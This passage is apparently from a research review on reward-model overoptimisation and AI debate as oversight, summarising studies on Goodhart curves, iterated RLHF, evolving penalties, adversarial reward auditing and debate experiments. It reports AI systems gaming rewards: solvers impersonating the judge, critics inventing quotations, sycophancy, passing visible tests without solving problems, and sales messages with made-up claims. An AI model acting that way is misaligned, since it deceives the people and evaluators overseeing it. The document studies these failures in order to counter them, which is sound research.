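Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the score improves at first and $\beta$ how quickly the improvement wears off, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

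Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then checked its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. This makes the fit more convincing than if they had chosen the curve after seeing all the data.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ mostly to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law and the decline, measured by $\beta$, mostly to the extremal variant. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so in this range a larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

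They could not find a clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

They proved this in a simplified model where the values of different answers are independent and normally distributed. They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and $\log M$ 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish between the two. The data do clearly rule out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

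Either way, the returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly. Under the square-root rule, doubling a gain that required 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the answers' values. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work adaptive collection, in which earlier results guide the choice of later comparisons.

All these curves rely on a simulated ground truth. The gold model is itself a neural network trained on preferences, so it may be easier for the smaller networks to imitate than people are, and its mistakes count as correct. Gao and colleagues point out that human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, which is another source of overoptimisation that their set-up leaves out. They also advise caution in extending the curves to models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy,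 since theirs could not.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

An obvious remedy is to stop now and then, collect preferences on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and each new reward model works as well near the current policy as the first did near the original one. Each round then adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, and the total is

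$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. The $\alpha$ term stays the same because new comparisons of the same quality are as noisy as the old ones.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), ran four rounds of reward model training and policy optimisation on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. Their models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy, 70 or 160 million in the reward models and 7 billion in the gold model. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels and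 optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that started afresh from the original model kept positive scores even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold score narrowed from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

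Wolf and colleagues compared training each new reward model on the newest comparisons only, on all the comparisons so far, and on a mixed sample no larger than a single round's data. Using all the comparisons worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, but it also gave the last reward model about four times as many comparisons as either alternative. The mixed sample, which covered old and new answers without adding data, did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. So most of the benefit of pooling probably comes from having more data, and less of it from keeping examples of old exploits.

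The result from training a reward model on only the newest comparisons is more useful for judging Sudhir's claim. That reward model had no more data than the first one, yet the policy trained against it avoided the collapse. The difference was that in the later rounds the gold model judged answers from a policy that had already exploited an earlier reward model, so the new data covered the kinds of answers on which the earlier model had failed.

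The second design choice was how to use the old reward models. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their parameters. With 70 million parameters, averaging either the scores or the parameters was not clearly better than using only the latest model. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to the results of pooled data by the fourth round.

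The third was where to start the policy in each round. Going back to the original policy every time was the most reliable option. When the policy instead continued from the end of the previous round, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Moving the starting point only part of the way towards the latest policy gave steady improvement on average, but did not rescue the runs that had overoptimised badly. Correcting the reward model does not undo what the policy has already learned from the faulty one, and long optimisation makes the policy's answers less varied, so even an accurate reward model has few good alternatives to reinforce.

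This matters for Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the prediction concerns a fixed distance divided into short rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues' first round was long enough to do serious damage. Together they suggest that engineers should retrain before the gold score falls, though they can see that score only in a simulation.

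### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, correct the measure much more often. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and adds a growing list of penalties. Every five training steps, a large language model, the proposer, reads 32 recent answers together with their rewards. It looks for bad habits in the answers that training is about to reinforce, and it can add one new penalty in plain words. A smaller model checks every later answer against the list. If an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ shows $N$ of the listed habits, its reward becomes

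$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,N,$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers trigger it any more.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on counselling and short stories by training a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and nearly all the stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, but a counsellor who begins most replies that way soon sounds mechanical. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect this fault, whereas the proposer is given 32 answers at once.

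Two outside benchmarks measured quality: MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while both benchmark scores eventually fell. Stopping at the best point would have closed much of the gap with Dynalize, whose final scores would still have been higher by 0.11 points in counselling and 1.6 in writing. Knowing when to stop also requires a trustworthy outside score.

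The evaluation has several weak points. GLM 5.2 writes the penalties, scores both benchmarks and plays the patient in MindEval. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rescore the counselling conversations, and both found gaps at least as large, but they did not do this for the stories. The counselling comparison also uses only two training runs, one with penalties and one without.

About half of Dynalize's lead in counselling late in training comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers natural wording and the absence of stock phrases. The penalties target much the same faults. On the other four criteria, the lead is 0.19 to 0.35 points. So Dynalize probably made the replies less formulaic, but the evidence that it produced a better counsellor is weaker, especially because language models did all the scoring.

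Four of the paper's five authors work at Sword Health, a health-care company. Outsiders can't repeat the counselling half of the study because the data are private and the reward model, which the company trained on judgements by clinical psychologists, is proprietary. The writing experiment used public prompts and a public reward model, so it is easier to check.

#### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

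Baldo and colleagues also tested two other possible fixes. In the first, the policy held a conversation of up to four replies with a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply in light of the earlier ones, so it could now in principle detect that the policy kept saying "Okay". The counselling score still rose and then fell while the reward continued to climb. With penalties added, the counselling score stayed high.

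The other remedy was to retrain the reward model on the faults that Dynalize had found. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so. Each new pair consisted of a faulty answer and an answer to the same prompt that had no listed faults and a high original reward. When they trained a new policy against the retrained model, its counselling score also rose and then fell, and the proposer found mostly different faults. The reward model's test accuracy had hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it did little to predict which exploits a policy would find.

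Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find new exploits after each repair, and that somebody has to watch for them during training. Their experiment supports this for one retraining with pairs that software had chosen. They did not test retraining with new judgements from psychologists. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, repeated retraining worked because it used fresh labels from the source of truth.

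### An opponent rewarded for finding errors

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train an agent to break the reward model, which neither of the previous methods does. This agent, called the Hacker, is a language model that earns reward for answers that the reward model overrates. A second network, the Auditor, learns to tell these answers from good ones based on the reward model's internal activity instead of its final score.

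Let $R$ be the reward model's score and $A$ the Auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that an answer is genuinely good. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language, the Hacker maximises

$$R + \lambda \log A,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the cost of looking suspicious. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's suspicious answers and on answers that people preferred, which Beigi and colleagues also checked against known results for each task.

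As in other contests of this kind, one side can get too far ahead, so after a warm-up period the Auditor learns only when the Hacker has recently been fooling it. It also keeps training on old answers that it still misjudges, much as AlphaStar's league kept its past players.

The final policy trains only after this contest has ended. Its reward is

$$R \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ makes the Auditor stricter. In one test, the Auditor gave good answers an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21, although the reward model scored the two groups almost equally. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer at the first level keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps about 4%.

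Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three faults. One was sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Another was excessive length, and the third was gaming coding tasks by satisfying the visible tests without solving the problem. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models they used, were:

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Average length (tokens) | Coding tasks gamed | Coding tasks solved |
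|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Hacker and Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The last column counts success on tests the policy had not seen, which are scored by a fixed rule rather than by another language model. The sycophancy test also uses questions with correct answers. Both are firmer evidence than a language model's general quality score, though GPT-4 classified which programs were gamed.

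Adv-RM, an earlier method for adversarial training of reward models, searches for answers on which several reward models disagree and retrains on them. It preserved usefulness well but left many of the faults in place. Beigi and colleagues explain that the reward models share biases from their common training data, so the models agree on answers that exploit them. Retraining on the Hacker's answers removed more faults, which suggests that an opponent rewarded for high scores finds more relevant errors than a search for disagreement does.

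The Auditor did even better. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to its continuous supervision, and say that a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model. But the Auditor is also frozen while the final policy trains, so both methods give that policy a fixed objective. The Auditor's advantage must come from something else, perhaps information in the reward model's internal activity that its single score leaves out.

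Freezing the Auditor is also a risk. Beigi and colleagues argue that it has already faced an opponent determined to evade it, so ordinary training will put it under less pressure. Yet when the reward is positive, its logarithm is

$$\log R + \gamma\log A.$$

Like the Hacker, the final policy is rewarded for a high $R$ and a high $A$, so training rewards it for finding answers that the Auditor wrongly accepts. In the experiments, true performance kept improving, or at least stayed in step with the reward, throughout training. The Auditor might still fail with longer training or a stronger policy.

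The results are also relevant to Sudhir's expectation that a supply of hard cases will produce general competence. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut the average answer length from 347 tokens to 178, close to the 162 reached by an Auditor trained on length. It helped much less with code, reducing gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. As with image classifiers, what the defender learned carried over well to related attacks but poorly to a different kind.

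### Which of these is an adaptive opponent?

All three methods change the measure in response to a system that exploits it, but they differ in who finds the errors and when the search stops.

| Method | Who finds the errors | What the finder is rewarded for | When the measure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining in rounds | The policy, as a side effect | A high reward | Between rounds |
| Dynalize | A language model that reads the policy's answers | Nothing | Up to every five steps |
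| Adversarial Reward Auditing | The Hacker | A high reward without detection | Only before the final training |

The Hacker best fits the definition of an adaptive opponent because it changes its behaviour to find the reward model's current weaknesses and benefits from each one. When the reward model is retrained in rounds, the policy plays a similar role, although it was not designed as a tester. It finds errors by optimising for reward, and the designer uses its answers to correct the reward model.

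Dynalize's proposer is less of an opponent than the Hacker, because its model and instructions stay the same throughout training and it is not rewarded for finding faults. In the first section's terms, it is a measurer that revises the measure. It can find a fault only after the fault appears in the policy's answers, whereas the Hacker can search for faults in advance.

Sudhir's claim is about an opponent that keeps searching while the system learns. Adversarial Reward Auditing has such an opponent but stops using it before the final policy starts training. Dynalize continues the search to the end of training, but without an opponent that learns. Letting the Hacker and the Auditor keep learning alongside the final policy would combine the two approaches and test Sudhir's claim more directly. It would also make training harder to keep stable, which is one reason Beigi and colleagues freeze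 the Auditor.

It is also hard to tell how much of Dynalize's benefit comes from adaptation. One could train a new policy from the start against a fixed list of all 20 penalties that Dynalize found for counselling, including those it later dropped. If the new policy did as well as the one trained with Dynalize, the benefit would come from a better fixed measure rather than from adaptation. The retraining experiment offers only indirect evidence that it wouldn't do as well, since the policy moved on to mostly new faults once the reward model had learned about the old ones. The retrained reward model may have learned about the old faults imperfectly or picked up new errors.

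### When policy and evaluator share a shortcut

Updating a measure along with the policy may not bring it closer to the true goal. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that policies and evaluators adapt to each other, "often converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". They attribute this to evaluators compressing complicated human aims into a simple score, so that very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same reward. If an AI judge supplies the new training labels, the evaluator also inherits that judge's mistakes.

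A small calculation shows why outside judgements matter. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers by an amount $b$. In each round a share $s$ of the new labels comes from people without this bias, and the rest come from an AI judge that is exactly as biased as the current reward model. If the next model learns the average bias of its labels, then

$$b_{\text{new}} = (1-s)\,b.$$

With no human labels, the bias towards long answers stays the same however often the engineers retrain. With 10% human labels, it takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size, and with 50% it takes four. If the human labellers slightly favour long answers, the bias settles at their level instead of at zero.

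Wolf and colleagues' gold model supplied such an anchor in every round and was correct by construction. In Dynalize, the only human judgements are those used to train the original reward model, and a language model classifies which habits are faults. If the proposer and the benchmark judges all miss the same fault, it won't appear on the list of penalties or in the scores. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor was trained on human preferences and on tasks with known results, so it is probably better anchored on the three faults they tested than on others.

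An opponent can also overfit its own scorer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* that an attacker trained only to raise a safety judge's score can get high scores for responses that have drifted from the original request.

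## Experiments where a judge decides the result

A reward model usually scores an answer without any argument against it as input. Debate adds an opponent who is rewarded for making that argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. The reward is still a proxy for the truth, but a false answer wins only if it persuades the judge despite the opponent's objections.

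### How debate should make false claims costly

A debate begins with a question or a proposed action. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and the designer trains both sides on the results. According to Quanta Magazine, Irving compared this to the self-play that improves game-playing programs.

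In OpenAI's example, an agent called Alice recommends Alaska to a person choosing a holiday, who can't easily tell whether it is the best choice. If Alice adds that September is dry there, a second agent, Bob, can produce a rainfall record that contradicts her, and the person then has only one number to check. Agents who still disagree can move to narrower claims until they reach one that the person can settle. If training works, Alice learns to avoid claims that Bob can refute.

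Many experiments leave out this narrowing. Anthropic (2023), for instance, described debates in which the judge reads one continuous dialogue and weighs all of it. It expected this format to be less brittle, but thought it would make some questions extremely laborious to resolve and others perhaps impossible.

The natural control is *consultancy*, in which a single advocate tries to persuade the same judge and nobody argues back. Let $t$ be the probability that the judge accepts a true answer, and $f$ the probability that the judge accepts the best false answer the system can find. If each accepted answer earns one point, the average reward for telling the truth instead of lying is

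$$t - f.$$

Suppose a consultant earns one point for each answer the judge accepts, and the judge accepts 90% of its true answers and 85% of its false ones. Honesty then raises its average score by only 0.05 points per answer. If an opponent brings these rates down to 80% and 40%, the advantage grows to 0.40 points, even though the judge rejects more true answers. If the opponent is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10% of answers, whether true or false, the advantage disappears. Debate therefore depends on false answers being easier to refute than true ones.

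### Training a solver with and without a critic

The newest training experiment supports debate, with a serious qualification. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

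In the control arm, the judge read each solution and gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate arm, a critic wrote a short case against the solution before the judge gave its verdicts, and the critic's reward was the share that went against the solver. The same model played both solver and critic. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a third arm where the answer key replaced the judge.

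Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider how long accuracy stayed near its peak more important than how high the peak was, because a designer without an answer key doesn't know when to stop.

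For stability, the debate arm also used a quarter of the other arm's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained its solver. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in fooling the judge. But the debate solver became more accurate than the other solver ever was, so it hadn't simply learned less.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to satisfy an AI judge on school mathematics problems, with no opponent to dispute its answers. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the model was instead rewarded for exactly matching the correct answers, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's pass rate was not inflated. Using more judges would not have solved the problem. After training, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that they had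 not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had previously accepted.

#### The critic can fool the judge too

In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will probably lead to such exploitation unless designers restrict the players. The researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

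In one experiment, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions and object only to important errors. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, because it was rewarded only when a solution was rejected. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic now invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. The solver's replies were not good examples of honest argument either, as they used capital letters and accusations against the critic.

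Kenton and colleagues also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic was learning to mislead the judge with spurious objections. These results are compatible because a judge can become much less accurate and still train the solver toward correct solutions, as long as it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones ($t > f$). Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are correct, its verdicts are right only 54% of the time, but a correct solution is five times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one.

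### Whether the critic has to learn

Sudhir's claim is about opponents who adapt, so it matters whether the critic has to learn during training. Kenton and colleagues think it must. In their preliminary experiments, debates with frozen critics did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every solution-critique pair. Arcadia could imitate training without training any models by selecting the solutions that did best with the judge, the critiques that did the most damage, or both.

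When Arcadia selected solutions by the judge's score alone, the solver won more often, but its accuracy fell on programming tasks and formal proofs. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on a set of visual puzzles. Adding an ordinary critic made the solver more accurate on the programming tasks and proofs, though it won less often. Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further gain. Arcadia does not rule out a small benefit, which could easily have gone unnoticed with so few questions.

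The disagreement may come from how hard each group pushed the solver. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions applies far less pressure than a long training run, and it can't teach the solver a trick that works across many questions, such as impersonating the judge. A frozen critic also differs from a fixed objective like IBM's price per line of code, because it reads each new solution and responds to it. But it can't get better at noticing the faults it misses. That limit may not matter until the solver has learned which faults those are. A direct test would train the same solver against a frozen critic and a learning one, with the same starting ability and number of steps.

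### What a second voice does for the judge

Earlier studies mostly tested whether debate helps a judge choose the right answer. In several of them, the judge answered questions about a story that only the debaters could see. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, found that the judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael warned that the second result was partly due to the judge, since it believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

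Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a judge whose stated confidence matched how often it was right, and trained the debaters to produce winning speeches instead of only choosing the best of several (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). Judge accuracy again rose significantly as debaters became more skilled, and debate was the only method for which it did. With the better judge, more skilful consultants no longer clearly lowered accuracy, but they didn't significantly raise it either.

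In these experiments, the debaters could also help the judge simply by quoting the hidden story. In 2024 Kenton and others tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images, where the judge often had all the relevant information. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered without help.

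In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when a critic helps if nothing is hidden. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, another copy of the stronger model also gave its opinion. The last column shows how much this changed the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally.

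| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The gains of 1.4 and −0.2 could be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

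Where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions, which lowers $f$. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. But the critic could agree with the solution and was not trained to win. The experiment therefore supports getting a good second opinion, but it doesn't show that a determined opponent keeps the first speaker honest.

#### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and several AI models as judges of arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. People who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

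There were two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. More than half of the debate group's improvement therefore only brought it up to chance. The consultancy group started at chance, so it had no such gain to make. The debate group's final score was still about 9 points higher, but comparing the groups' improvement makes debate's advantage look larger.

When not prompted to hold a particular belief, the AI judge GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Combining people's votes worked better than relying on individuals, with weighted voting raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but weighted voting brought no significant gain for groups of AI judges.

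Having an opponent also doesn't remove judges' cognitive biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates in which one debater's case used such a bias. Among judges who didn't decide by looking for inconsistencies, 119 out of 188 sided with that debater. Only 2 of the 8 who did look for inconsistencies sided with that debater, but the group is too small to prove much. Noticing the bias didn't seem to help, since 8 of the 13 judges who alluded to it still chose the debater who used it.

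### Sudhir's measure of the reward for honesty

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing methods of oversight. On a sample of school mathematics questions, a judge that believed whatever Claude 3.5 Sonnet said would usually be right, because the model chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. But such a judge would provide no oversight, and would give a dishonest system full marks.

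They also object to using consultancy as a control when the experimenters assign the consultant a random answer. Half the time, the judge then hears only the wrong side, so a judge who hears both sides will naturally do better. Debate's advantage over such a poor method doesn't show that debate is a good one.

Their alternative is the *agent score difference*. The experimenters run each question twice, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. If the judge gives these answers probabilities $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{false}}$ in the two runs, the difference is

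$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, it is about 0.29. Like $t-f$, this measures how much better off the AI is when it argues for the truth. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs in which the judge may have heard different arguments.

Sudhir and colleagues' experiment used a related score that runs from −2 to 2. GPT-4o mini judged 100 school mathematics questions, and the advocates were stronger models, some with a calculator.

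| Method | Average reward for honesty |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, in which the judge can ask questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scored best, but only slightly better than the judge alone. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the scores imply that the judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 85%, compared with 81% when it heard no argument. Consultancy, in which the judge talks to an unopposed advocate, had a much larger effect, leaving this judge far worse at rewarding honesty than when it heard no argument.

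Sudhir and colleagues also found that the reward for honesty rose with the skill of the debaters, as in Khan and colleagues' work, while consultancy showed no clear trend. But part of the trend in debate may follow from how they measured skill. Their measure was the score an agent would expect if it tended to choose whichever answer scored higher. In a simultaneous debate, that score rises automatically as the judge gives more credit to the truth. The trend also rests on only five kinds of advocate.

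The benchmark can't show what training would do, because it relies on models that argue dishonestly when told to. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned its most effective tricks only during training. The benchmark also reports averages, whereas a system in training may find the rare question on which lying earns a high reward. Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring the worst cases in future work.

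### Rivals for the same audience

Competition can also make models less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winning one. In the version below, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

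El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original. The second column shows how far the trained model's share of the audience's choices exceeded 50%, and the last two columns show how often GPT-4o found the fault in the messages.

| Task and model | Gain in points | Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
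| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The faults became more common in five of these six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. Some other changes are tiny. Qwen's rise in sales misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches out of 1,024 and brought almost no extra sales. The paper's summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

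Real people, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. But trained models' descriptions can contain falsehoods. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product information didn't mention silicone.

In a debate, an opponent could have won by pointing this out. El and Zou's competitors could not see or reply to each other's messages, so neither could gain by exposing the other. A rival who wanted more sales could only write a more attractive pitch, which might mean making up a better material. Rankings of AI models by public vote have the same structure. This kind of competition gives the audience a choice but does not lower $f$.

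This also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about Sudhir's claim. Letting each seller answer the other's pitch would show how much of the dishonesty comes from the lack of an opponent. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that some sellers would then invent faults in their rivals' products.

### Flaws that the opponent can't find

Even an honest and motivated opponent can fail to refute a lie. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a debater presents a 100-step calculation that leads to a false answer. One step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The opponent may know from another calculation that the answer is false, but still can't identify the wrong step in this one.

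If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one step, an opponent who picks that step at random will expose the mistake 1% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees a correct step and has no reason to reject the answer. Narrowing the debate to one step was meant to help the judge, but it fails here because nobody knows which step is wrong. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know either, so training could reward such arguments without the debater planning to hide anything.

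Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) responded with *prover-estimator debate*. One side, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other side, the estimator, gives each a probability and doesn't have to name the false one. In the example, it can give every step a 99% chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. To win, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't reliably do without knowing where the flaw is.

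Small errors in the estimates add up. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have about a 90% chance. Few judges could tell a 99% claim from a 99.9% one, but that difference changes the outcome. The guarantee therefore holds only if the honest side has an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes. The guarantee is theoretical, and whether real arguments usually meet this condition is an open question.

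### Unequal debaters

Debate also assumes that the two sides are about equally skilled. Suppose that arguing for the truth gives a debater a 100-point advantage on the chess rating scale. Between equally skilled debaters, the honest one would win about 64% of the time. If the dishonest debater were 200 points stronger, the honest one would win about 36% of the time, and training would reward lying.

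In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, debaters with greater general ability were no better at getting the judge to accept a false answer, while stronger judges were better at resisting it. On one of the other three question sets, neither side's performance changed much with general ability.

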